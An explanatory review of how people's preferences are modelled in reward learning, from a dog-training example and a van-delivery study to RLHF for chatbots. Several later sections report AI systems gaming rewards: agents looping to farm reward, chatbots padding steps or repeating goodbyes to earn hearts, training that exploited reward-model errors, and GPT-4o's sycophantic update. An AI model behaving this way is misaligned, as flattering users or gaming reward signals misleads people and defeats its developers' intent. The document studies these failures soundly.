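Suppose the dog is on a long straight path, four steps from the house, and each step has a reward of −1 because its owner wants it home quickly. In one clip the dog takes two steps towards the house, and in the other it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the standard model predicts that the owner is equally likely to pick either clip, although she would surely pick the one where the dog is heading home.

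Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare clips by regret, which measures how far the agent's choices fell short of the best possible ones. The regret of a step is the value of the state under an optimal policy, $V^*$, minus the value of the action taken there, $Q^*$. When every action has a certain result, the intermediate values cancel and the regret of a whole clip is

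$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big[\Sigma_\sigma+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

With a cost of 1 per step and no discounting, the value of a tile is minus its distance from the house.

| Clip | Sum of rewards | Value at the start | Value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the house | −2 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the house | −2 | −4 | −6 | 4 |

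The regret model applies the same logistic formula to the difference in regret and gives a probability of 0.98 that the owner picks the dog walking home.

Summing rewards can also rank the wrong clip higher. In another example from the 2022 paper, one car speeds towards a brick wall but the clip ends before it crashes, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second car's sum, but the first car's crash falls outside its clip, so the car that is about to crash has the higher sum.

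Regret is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed. The advantage that COACH uses compares a step with what the learner usually does, whereas regret compares it with the best available step. A slow detour therefore has the same regret whether the dog usually performs well or badly. The regret model captures people's habit of judging actions, but it doesn't account for the learner's competence.

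### The van, the sheep and the coins

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught Mechanical Turk workers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the game. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick road. Some tiles also held a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1. Participants learned these amounts and drove the van on practice maps. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell".

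The team dropped people who understood the game poorly or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The team measured how well each model predicted comparisons it had not been fitted to.

| Preference model | Prediction error (cross-entropy, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicts people's choices better than summed reward does, but by less than the dog example suggests. An error of 0.57 means roughly that the regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward. Neither model could do well on pairs that people called "same", which keeps both errors high. The game also put the regret model at a disadvantage, because the team designed it so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to work out the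 best route from most tiles.

A more direct check used only pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward. Within these groups, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, with correlations of at least 0.3. So people were paying attention to something that summed reward doesn't measure.

The choice of model mattered most when data was scarce. The team divided the comparisons into smaller sets and learned a reward function from each. Both models always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 comparisons or more, but the regret model did so more often with between 18 and 90. The team had even collected some of the pairs solely to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, it did worse than moving at random.

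The study doesn't settle whether people judge what an agent did or where it ended up. Each move in the game always had the same result, so regret depended only on the rewards and the values of the start and end positions. A rater who ignored the van's decisions and considered only whether it was better placed than before would give exactly the same answers as one who judged each turn. Their answers would differ only when luck plays a part. For example, only a rater who judges outcomes would approve of buying a lottery ticket because it happened to win.

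### When a program takes advantage for reward

Most systems still assume that people choose between behaviours by summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out what happens if people choose by regret instead. In that case, the program learns an estimate of the optimal advantage but treats it as reward and adds it up over time.

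The mistake is harmless if the estimate is perfect. On the dog's path, a step towards the house has an optimal advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. In every state the best action scores 0 and all others score less, so no loop can have a positive total. Taking the best action in every state is therefore optimal for the dog, whatever its discount factor. When people praise correct steps, they give a positive number, so a loop can have a positive total.

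But comparisons don't fix the zero point of the reward. Both clips have the same number of steps, so adding a constant to the reward for every step raises both sums equally and leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The owner's choices fit rewards of 0 for a step forward and −2 for a step back, but they fit +1.5 and −0.5 equally well. With the second pair, a round trip earns +1, and a dog that doesn't discount will walk back and forth forever, as it did with its owner's praise and scolding. Subtracting a constant from 0 and −2 instead makes the reward for every step negative, and the agent then hurries towards any ending, including a bad one.

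One remedy is to let clips run on after the task ends, with a reward of 0 for each remaining step. Suppose two clips each last three steps. In the first, the dog starts one step from the house, goes in and rests for two steps. In the second, it starts a little further away and steps forward, back and forward again. With rewards of +1.5 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, the first clip totals 1.5 and the second 2.5, so the model would predict that the owner prefers the pacing dog. She doesn't, so fitting the model to her choices lowers the constant. In tests on 30 random grids, such clips brought the best score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.

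To see how much the remaining error matters, Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 trials on 90 small grids. They compared an agent that added up the learned numbers with one that took the action with the highest number in each state. The two performed equally well in all but 75 trials. In 73 of those, the difference matched what the best available loop predicted. The agent that added up the numbers never finished if that loop was positive, and always finished if all loops were negative, whether or not it should have. In the other two trials, both agents were close to optimal.

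This may be why the standard model works so well in practice even though it describes people poorly. But all the choices in these trials came from a simulated rater who followed the regret model. The analysis therefore shows what a program would do with such choices, but not how often real people's choices produce a loop. Knox and colleagues also don't know what makes the learned loops positive or negative, and they warn designers not to rely on the standard model being safe.

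### Learning a policy without a reward function

If the numbers are advantages, an agent can act on them directly and has no reason to add them up. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, CPL, that learns a policy directly from the comparisons, without first learning the numbers.

It relies on a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The best policy for such an agent picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its advantage, so the advantage can be read off the policy:

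$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Substituting this into the regret model gives the probability of a choice in terms of the policy alone:

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\sum_{\sigma_2}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)$$

Training adjusts the policy until it predicts the rater's choices as well as possible. Suppose the dog can only go forward or back, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are 1, and the owner picks the homeward clip 98.2% of the time. A policy that chooses at random predicts that the owner will pick this clip 50% of the time. A policy that goes forward with probability 0.88 on every tile predicts 98.2%, so training settles on that policy.

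The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so there is no arbitrary constant that could be set wrongly. Hejna and colleagues prove that the learned policy is always optimal for some reward function, and that with unlimited choices from a rater who follows the regret model, it is optimal for the rater's own reward function.

When data is limited, many policies can fit it equally well. Suppose the dog could also jump the fence, which no clip shows. A policy that jumps nine times in ten, and otherwise goes forward or back in the same ratio as before, predicts the owner's choices just as accurately. CPL therefore gives the rejected clip slightly less weight in the formula, which favours policies that keep to the actions shown in the clips.

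The main tests used six tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer. A program that calculated regret made the comparisons, so they matched CPL's assumption. When the robot received exact positions and each clip appeared in one comparison, CPL did better on five of the six tasks than a method that first learns a reward model. When the robot had to work from images, the two methods did about equally well on most tasks, and CPL took 10.2 hours to train, compared with 16.5 for the other method.

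There is much less evidence from human comparisons. Hejna and colleagues used existing human choices about two simulated walking robots, in datasets of 100 or 500 comparisons each.

| Robot and recordings | Human comparisons | Score with a reward model | Score with CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, average and expert | 100 | 99.9 | 109.2 |
| Walker, practice | 500 | 71.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, average and expert | 100 | 88.6 | 109.1 |
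| Hopper, practice | 500 | 60.2 | 72.4 |

Because there were so few choices, the team first trained a separate model to imitate the rater and used it to label more pairs. They suspect that CPL did badly on the walker's practice recordings because a single person had made the choices using rules planned in advance, which may not match regret. If so, CPL is sensitive to the rater's habits, like SABL and COACH. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on CPL to learn safe behaviour from recorded data, and shares its premise that people choose by regret.

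### Changing the rater to fit the model

A designer can also try to bring people's choices closer to the model the program assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of doing this with the delivery game. They tried to change how people turned their goals for the van into a choice between clips, but not the goals themselves.

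| Change to the task | People per group | Closer to summed reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's sum or regret on screen | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No detectable change |
| Reword the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

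The significance tests treat every comparison as a separate observation, but a group of ten people supplied up to 500 of them. The p-values are therefore stronger evidence about these participants than about raters in general.

Showing the numbers on screen only works if the designer already knows the reward function, so it is a proof of concept. Teaching is more practical, but calculating regret is hard. People who had learned to do it reported less focus in the new game than those who had learned to add up rewards, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the effort had tired them out. The regret group also had less to gain from training, because untrained raters in the new game already followed the regret model more closely than trained raters followed the summed-reward model.

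A model of how people choose can work poorly for learning rewards even when people follow it. Raters who had learned to compare behaviours by their summed rewards did so faithfully, but a program that assumed this method learned poor rewards from their choices. The team attributes this to the limited information that sums provide.

The easiest change is to reword the question. "Which path do you prefer?" was replaced with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to elicit preferences based on summed reward, and with "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to elicit preferences based on regret. Only the wording about immediate outcomes had a significant effect.

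The team then added luck to the game through tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random. This separates people who judge decisions from people who judge where the van ended up. One group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which should have drawn attention to the result, but their choices shifted significantly towards the model of good decisions. Wording evidently matters, but designers can't yet predict its effect well enough to rely on a question without testing it.

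### Turning live scores into comparisons

Someone who trains an agent live can't easily compare clips, because they see only one behaviour at a time. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) returned to scores and made them easier to give. Fifty adults with no training in the method rated an agent continuously by moving the mouse over a scale as they watched. The agent played three games from images: bowling, finding treasure in a maze, and chasing an opponent who hides.

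GUIDE takes each score as reward and adds it to the game's own:

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{human}}+r_t^{\text{game}}$$

Ten minutes of feedback raised success rates by up to 30% over the same learning algorithm without people. This result is compatible with the experiments in which dogs went in circles for praise, because no loop in either maze game can have a positive total. Each step subtracts 1, and scores run from −1 to +1, so even a score of +1 at every step only cancels the penalty for moving. Each attempt at finding the treasure also lasts at most 15 seconds.

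While people give feedback, GUIDE also trains a network to imitate their scoring, so that the agent can continue learning after they leave. This method assumes that a person's score depends only on what the agent sees and does. *Pref-GUIDE* (by Zhengran Ji and Boyuan Chen) does not assume that scores mean the same thing throughout a session. It uses the recordings from GUIDE and compares scores only within five-second windows, in which the person's standards have little time to change. Each window holds ten short clips, which yield 45 pairs. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. A reward model is then trained on these pairs with the standard logistic formula.

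A second version, Voting, trains one reward model per person and lets all 50 models vote on every pair. The size of the majority becomes the label, so a narrow vote counts as a weak preference.

| Method | 15 people with the best cognitive test scores | All 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| Pref-GUIDE, one person's model | Better than GUIDE in all three games | Slightly worse than GUIDE at finding treasure |
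| Pref-GUIDE Voting | Best overall | Best overall, with little loss from including everyone |

Voting did better than rewards that experts had written by hand for the two maze games. Much of its advantage must come from combining people's feedback, since the windows alone didn't help with finding treasure when everyone took part.

Ji and Chen believe that people first reward an agent for exploring and later expect it to head for the goal. They point out that the same person gave similar clips very different scores. When they plotted each person's clips with similar ones close together, they found no clear pattern in the scores, though this result was less clear for bowling. They also matched one participant's clips with near-identical clips at least 100 time steps away, and the scores within a pair often differed widely.

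Drifting standards would produce these results, but so would carelessness, because random variation in how a person moves the mouse also gives similar clips different scores. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether the gap between scores grows with the time between clips, and whether later scores tend to be higher or lower. The clips may also differ in ways that matter to a person but barely change the image, such as which way the agent is about to turn.

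Removing the windows made the agents worse, which is better evidence that scores from nearby moments are easier to compare. But nearby clips also tend to come from the same attempt and the same part of the maze, and that alone could make them easier to compare. In the study by Yu and colleagues, many people's average scores changed when they rated the same robot clips again, which is firmer evidence of drift. But it doesn't support Ji and Chen's explanation, because the robot wasn't learning.

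If standards do drift, comparing behaviours within short windows only partly solves the problem. It removes the effect of a general rise or fall in strictness, but not of a change in which behaviour people prefer. If people prefer exploring early on and dislike it later, the early comparisons will conflict with the late ones, and a single reward model has to average them.

### What can still change a comparison

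Of the three properties, comparisons most reduce the effect of context. They also prevent a drop in praise from being mistaken for a worse result. They help least with people's tendency to judge actions, because a program can still add up these judgements even though people never meant them as amounts.

Metz and colleagues, whose framework draws on a survey of 141 papers, treat all feedback as a measurement that depends on the states of the interface, the agent and the person, including what the person knows and how tired they are. A comparison would be independent of context if it stayed the same when these states changed.

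The agent's ability matters less than it does for scores. If a rater judges two actions in the same state by their advantage over the agent's current behaviour, the agent's usual standard drops out:

$$A^\pi(s,a_1)-A^\pi(s,a_2)=Q^\pi(s,a_1)-Q^\pi(s,a_2)$$

In a comparison, a step worth 5 ranks above one worth 0 and below one worth 10, whatever the dog normally does. The reversal that MacGlashan and colleagues found in people's scores should therefore disappear when people compare behaviours instead. Repeating their experiment with pairs of clips would test this.

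The dog's ability can still affect which clip is better, because it affects what happens after the clip ends. Suppose one clip ends beside the house, with a pond on the other side, and another ends on a longer but safe path. For a skilled dog, the position by the house is worth 10 and the safe path 8. A clumsy dog may well fall into the pond, so the position by the house is worth 0 to it, and the safe path 8. A careful owner would change her choice as the dog improves. The regret model can't represent this change because it assumes perfect behaviour after the clip. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention a related model, by Marklund and Van Roy, that doesn't make this assumption.

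A comparison records which behaviour someone prefers, but not how strongly. An owner therefore can't gradually praise the correct step less, so a learner won't mistake her satisfaction for disappointment. But a tired rater can still answer at random or always pick the clip on the left. And once the agent has mastered the task, both clips may show equally good behaviour, which leaves even an attentive rater with little basis for choosing.

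## What carries over to the training of language models?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that write text one small piece at a time. Developers commonly refine these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The experiments with dogs, robots and vans suggest what might go wrong with this training, although judging a page of text differs from scoring a dog's step.

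### One answer, one score

When a rater scores a whole answer once, the answer counts as a single action. The attempt ends with that score, so a chatbot cannot enter a positive reward cycle the way the dog could, by stepping back from the house and earning its praise again. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues has a section on treating RLHF this way, as a "bandit problem", named after the slot machine, where every pull is a separate bet.

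Developers can keep to this approach even for long chats. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The training software takes a fixed conversation up to some point and improves only the next reply. The models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, which looks like the dog pacing in front of the house. But the reward model scored each reply only once, so the models didn't earn a new reward for each repetition. A penalty for long replies and some other fixes cut the rate of such loops by 57.8%.

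Training one reply at a time does make the agent short-sighted again. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people leave on messages from Meta's chatbot. People often left a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The trained models said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The model trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

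A model that maximises its total score over a conversation would have the opposite incentive. Suppose an ordinary reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a heart, and a goodbye has a 2 in 1,000 chance but ends the conversation. A model that maximises the score of its next reply says goodbye at once, while one that maximises the total delays its goodbye for as long as the user keeps answering, because every extra reply is another chance of a heart. Conversations can therefore contain positive reward cycles once a developer sums scores over many turns.

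### Steps and outcomes in longer tasks

Assistants that search the web or run programs take many steps before they answer. Developers can score the result alone (an outcome reward) or the steps along the way (a process reward). According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), process rewards give denser feedback but are harder to collect and easier for a model to exploit if the designer specifies them badly.

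A formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how this can happen. The score $r_k$ for step $k$ is the probability that the solution will end up correct, given the steps so far. The total over $K$ steps is

$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma^{K-k}\,r_k$$

With γ = 1, a solution of three steps that each score 0.9 totals 2.7, and a solution of ten such steps totals 9. A model that maximised this total would pad its solutions. The total counts the same success many times, as the sum of the owner's praise did. A designer could instead use the potential-based form and reward only the change in probability from one step to the next.

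Recent systems limit the problem in various ways. *AdaReasoner* (2026), which trains a model to use tools on images, averages the tool-use scores over all turns and scores accuracy only on the last one. Padding can then dilute a bad step but can't raise the total without limit. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains a research assistant on a score for its final answer and subtracts a penalty if it repeats a search. However, *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that scoring only the result gives an agent too little information to improve its choice of tools.

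*Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) compares two versions of a supervising model that sorts cases into validity classes and calls on specialised sub-agents for evidence. One version learns only from whether its final classification is correct. The other learns from a reward that gives equal weight to the classification and the quality of its calls. This reward is limited to a total between −4 and +4, so extra calls can't increase it indefinitely. The comparison covers what a model learns from a designed reward, but not how people would score the same steps.

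*Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) provides some evidence about how people rate an assistant that guides them through recipes and DIY. Users who never started the task gave an average rating of 3.05, those who started gave 3.84, and those who finished gave 4.17. Ratings rose with the outcome, although good help also makes people more likely to finish. Outside annotators who later judged the conversations agreed with users on whether a rating should be positive or negative only 61% of the time, compared with 80% among themselves. The study attributes this to the annotators' stricter criteria, but it may also matter that they had not done the tasks themselves.

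None of these studies asked raters to judge good and bad steps that led to the same result, as the garden experiment did. We can therefore only infer by analogy that people rating language models also prefer to judge actions rather than results.

### What a rating depends on besides the answer

Ghafouri and colleagues provide more direct evidence on context. They looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once, on scales of about 100 points. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a dataset about harmful prompts, the researchers identified pairs that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. The largest gap was between two requests for help overriding a reactor's safety systems, which one person rated 100 and 0.

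Raters also fill in criteria that nobody has stated. One person takes "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting, and a third practical. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that asking people to rate the same answer again won't reveal these differences, because each person can apply their own meaning consistently.

How a rater judges an answer in a comparison also depends on the competing answer. *Llama 2* (2023) reports on more than a million comparisons that Meta collected in 14 weekly batches. As better models supplied the answers, raters called one answer "significantly better" less often and chose "negligibly better or unsure" far more often. The raters could have kept the same standards throughout, because an answer that was clearly better than an early model's attempt might be only slightly better than a later model's.

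Meta's work on AI characters offers a closer parallel to policy-dependent feedback. Nie and colleagues ask annotators whether a reply is "templated", meaning that it repeats a phrase or pattern from other replies or conversations. The correct answer depends on what the model usually writes. An "OMG" may be charming the first time but tiresome in every third reply. The team also changed its annotation guidelines after one version of the model used too many emojis, so a reply could get a worse rating than before because of what the model had written elsewhere. The reward model can't take this into account directly, because its input is only the instructions, the conversation and the reply.

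This still falls short of the experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, who kept the dog's action the same and varied its past performance. In an equivalent test, raters would see the same answer, described as coming from a weak, average or strong model. None of the studies here includes such a test.

### Why developers keep collecting comparisons

A reward model learns from answers written by earlier versions of the language model, but training then changes how the language model writes, so developers keep collecting comparisons. For example, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes weekly updates to the pool of models that supplied answers for comparisons in its multimodal work on images and text.

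Nie and colleagues measured how quickly a reward model goes out of date. They trained four models, each on all the comparisons collected up to a certain month of 2024. They then tested how often each model predicted the annotators' choices in each batch, where guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
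| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Reward models were much less accurate on batches collected after their training data. A reward model trained on the later comparisons predicted them as well as the September model predicted its own batch, so the later comparisons weren't simply harder. Either the conversations and replies or the way people judged them had changed in a way that a model could learn.

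The first column shows that predictions for September stayed as accurate after learning from the December batch as they were before. They should have become worse if annotators had turned against replies they used to like. This favours the simpler explanation that the replies changed while the annotators' standards mostly stayed the same. Nie and colleagues attribute this stability to their decision to keep the annotation guidelines nearly constant. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a large reward model might recognise the style of each period and learn a separate standard for it.

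Developers would need to keep collecting comparisons even if every rater's standards were fixed, because a reward model can be badly wrong about kinds of answers that weren't in its training data. So the fact that they keep collecting them doesn't necessarily mean that raters grow stricter as the model improves, as the dog's owner did with her dog. In one of Meta's updates, the reward model trained on users' conversations scored the new version's replies higher 70.7% of the time, while the one trained on internal conversations did so 43.7% of the time. In a live test, one measure of active users' engagement with the characters was 2.9% lower than with the previous version. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and now treats win rates above 65% as a warning.

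Recent prompts also help. Nie and colleagues trained one copy of a model on recent conversations and another on conversations with older versions. The first scored 10.6% higher on the same measure of engagement.

### Do raters change over time?

Raters of language models often disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to queries they had once put to ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, though with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance.

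People can probably judge how similar two answers are more consistently than they can judge which one they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order of the answers reversed, no rating changed by more than one point.

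Drift is a shift in one direction, which makes it different from inconsistency. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) found such a shift, though in a different task, where two annotators marked annoying phrases in research papers. One annotator marked 5.6% of recent items in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so fatigue during a session is an unlikely cause. The team had analysed the first batch before the annotators labelled the second, and this may have influenced what this annotator noticed. The other annotator's rate was steady after the first fifth of the items.

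None of these studies measures whether people become less generous to a language model as it improves, as they did with the dog. Simple choices between two answers couldn't reveal this. Ratings from ordinary users could, but users rarely give them.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers at Google who used a coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Han and colleagues report that only about 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot get a heart.

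Han and colleagues labelled every message without a heart as 0, so a satisfied user who didn't react counted the same as an annoyed one. They also increased the share of messages with hearts to 10% of the training data to give the reward model enough positive examples. The model still gave lower scores to some correct refusals, because people seldom react warmly to a refusal. The team relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

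The few ratings that users give aren't a fair sample of their opinions. In the study of recipes and DIY, ratings clustered at 1 and 5, which suggests that people mostly responded after a very good or very bad experience. Asking everyone for a rating creates a different bias. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), people gave many perfect scores but were much less favourable when interviewed about the same chat.

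The group giving ratings can change as well. Nam and colleagues also estimated satisfaction from the tone of developers' messages. Developers who sounded less satisfied in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four (a correlation of 0.15). If unhappy users leave, average ratings can rise even if the model doesn't improve, the reverse of what happened with Cobot.

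A developer could try to model such changes directly. Meta's reward models are trained on all batches so far, but their input includes neither the date nor the rater, so they can't represent a person changing their mind about the same reply. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss reward models with separate settings for each annotator, but object that these models still treat having an unstable preference and having no preference as the same kind of noise.

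### Thumbs-up in the reward for GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

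OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also observed that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The account shows that user ratings entered the reward and that the resulting model was sycophantic, but not that the ratings were the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It reported no test of the same update without the thumbs signal. The two posts also differ on how new that signal was. The later one describes an additional reward signal introduced with the update, while the earlier one presents thumbs ratings as a regular part of how OpenAI shapes its models.

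Han and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on Meta's chatbot. They trained three versions that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted hearts, and assigned users to them at random. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
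| 0.1 | 9.7% more | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% more | 16% lower | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores came from a reward model fitted to annotators' comparisons. The versions trained on hearts also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. This is good evidence that rewarding users' reactions can change a chatbot's manner and make it less useful, though the experiment didn't measure flattery. A live test can miss this problem, because users gave the most hearts to the version with the lowest helpfulness score. OpenAI's live tests had also looked positive. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

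A fixed preference for agreeable answers is enough to produce either case, even if raters never change their standards or give less praise over time. Someone who clicks thumbs-up is reporting that they liked the answer, which is only part of what the developer wants to know.

### How much training still depends on people

Human ratings are now one source of reward among several. The factors OpenAI lists include whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. For mathematics and programming, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes checking the final answer for an exact match, while open-ended tasks still need a learned reward model. For Meta's characters, where there is no correct answer, the main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators. Nie and colleagues found signals from ordinary users too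 noisy for more than a supporting role.

None of these works quantifies the balance between people and automated checks. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human ratings may become less important, but argue that these ratings remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

An exact-match check applies the same standard however many answers it has marked and however much the model improves. When no exact answer exists, developers often use another language model as the judge. *Long-MDR* did this, and repeated judgements of the same answer could vary slightly. Such a judge may also disagree with the people it stands in for. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose between an answer that drew on their personal details and one that did not. A language-model judge that saw the same details predicted their clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and it chose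 the personalised answers far more often than they did. With ordinary instructions for using those details, participants preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the plain one in 41.9%.
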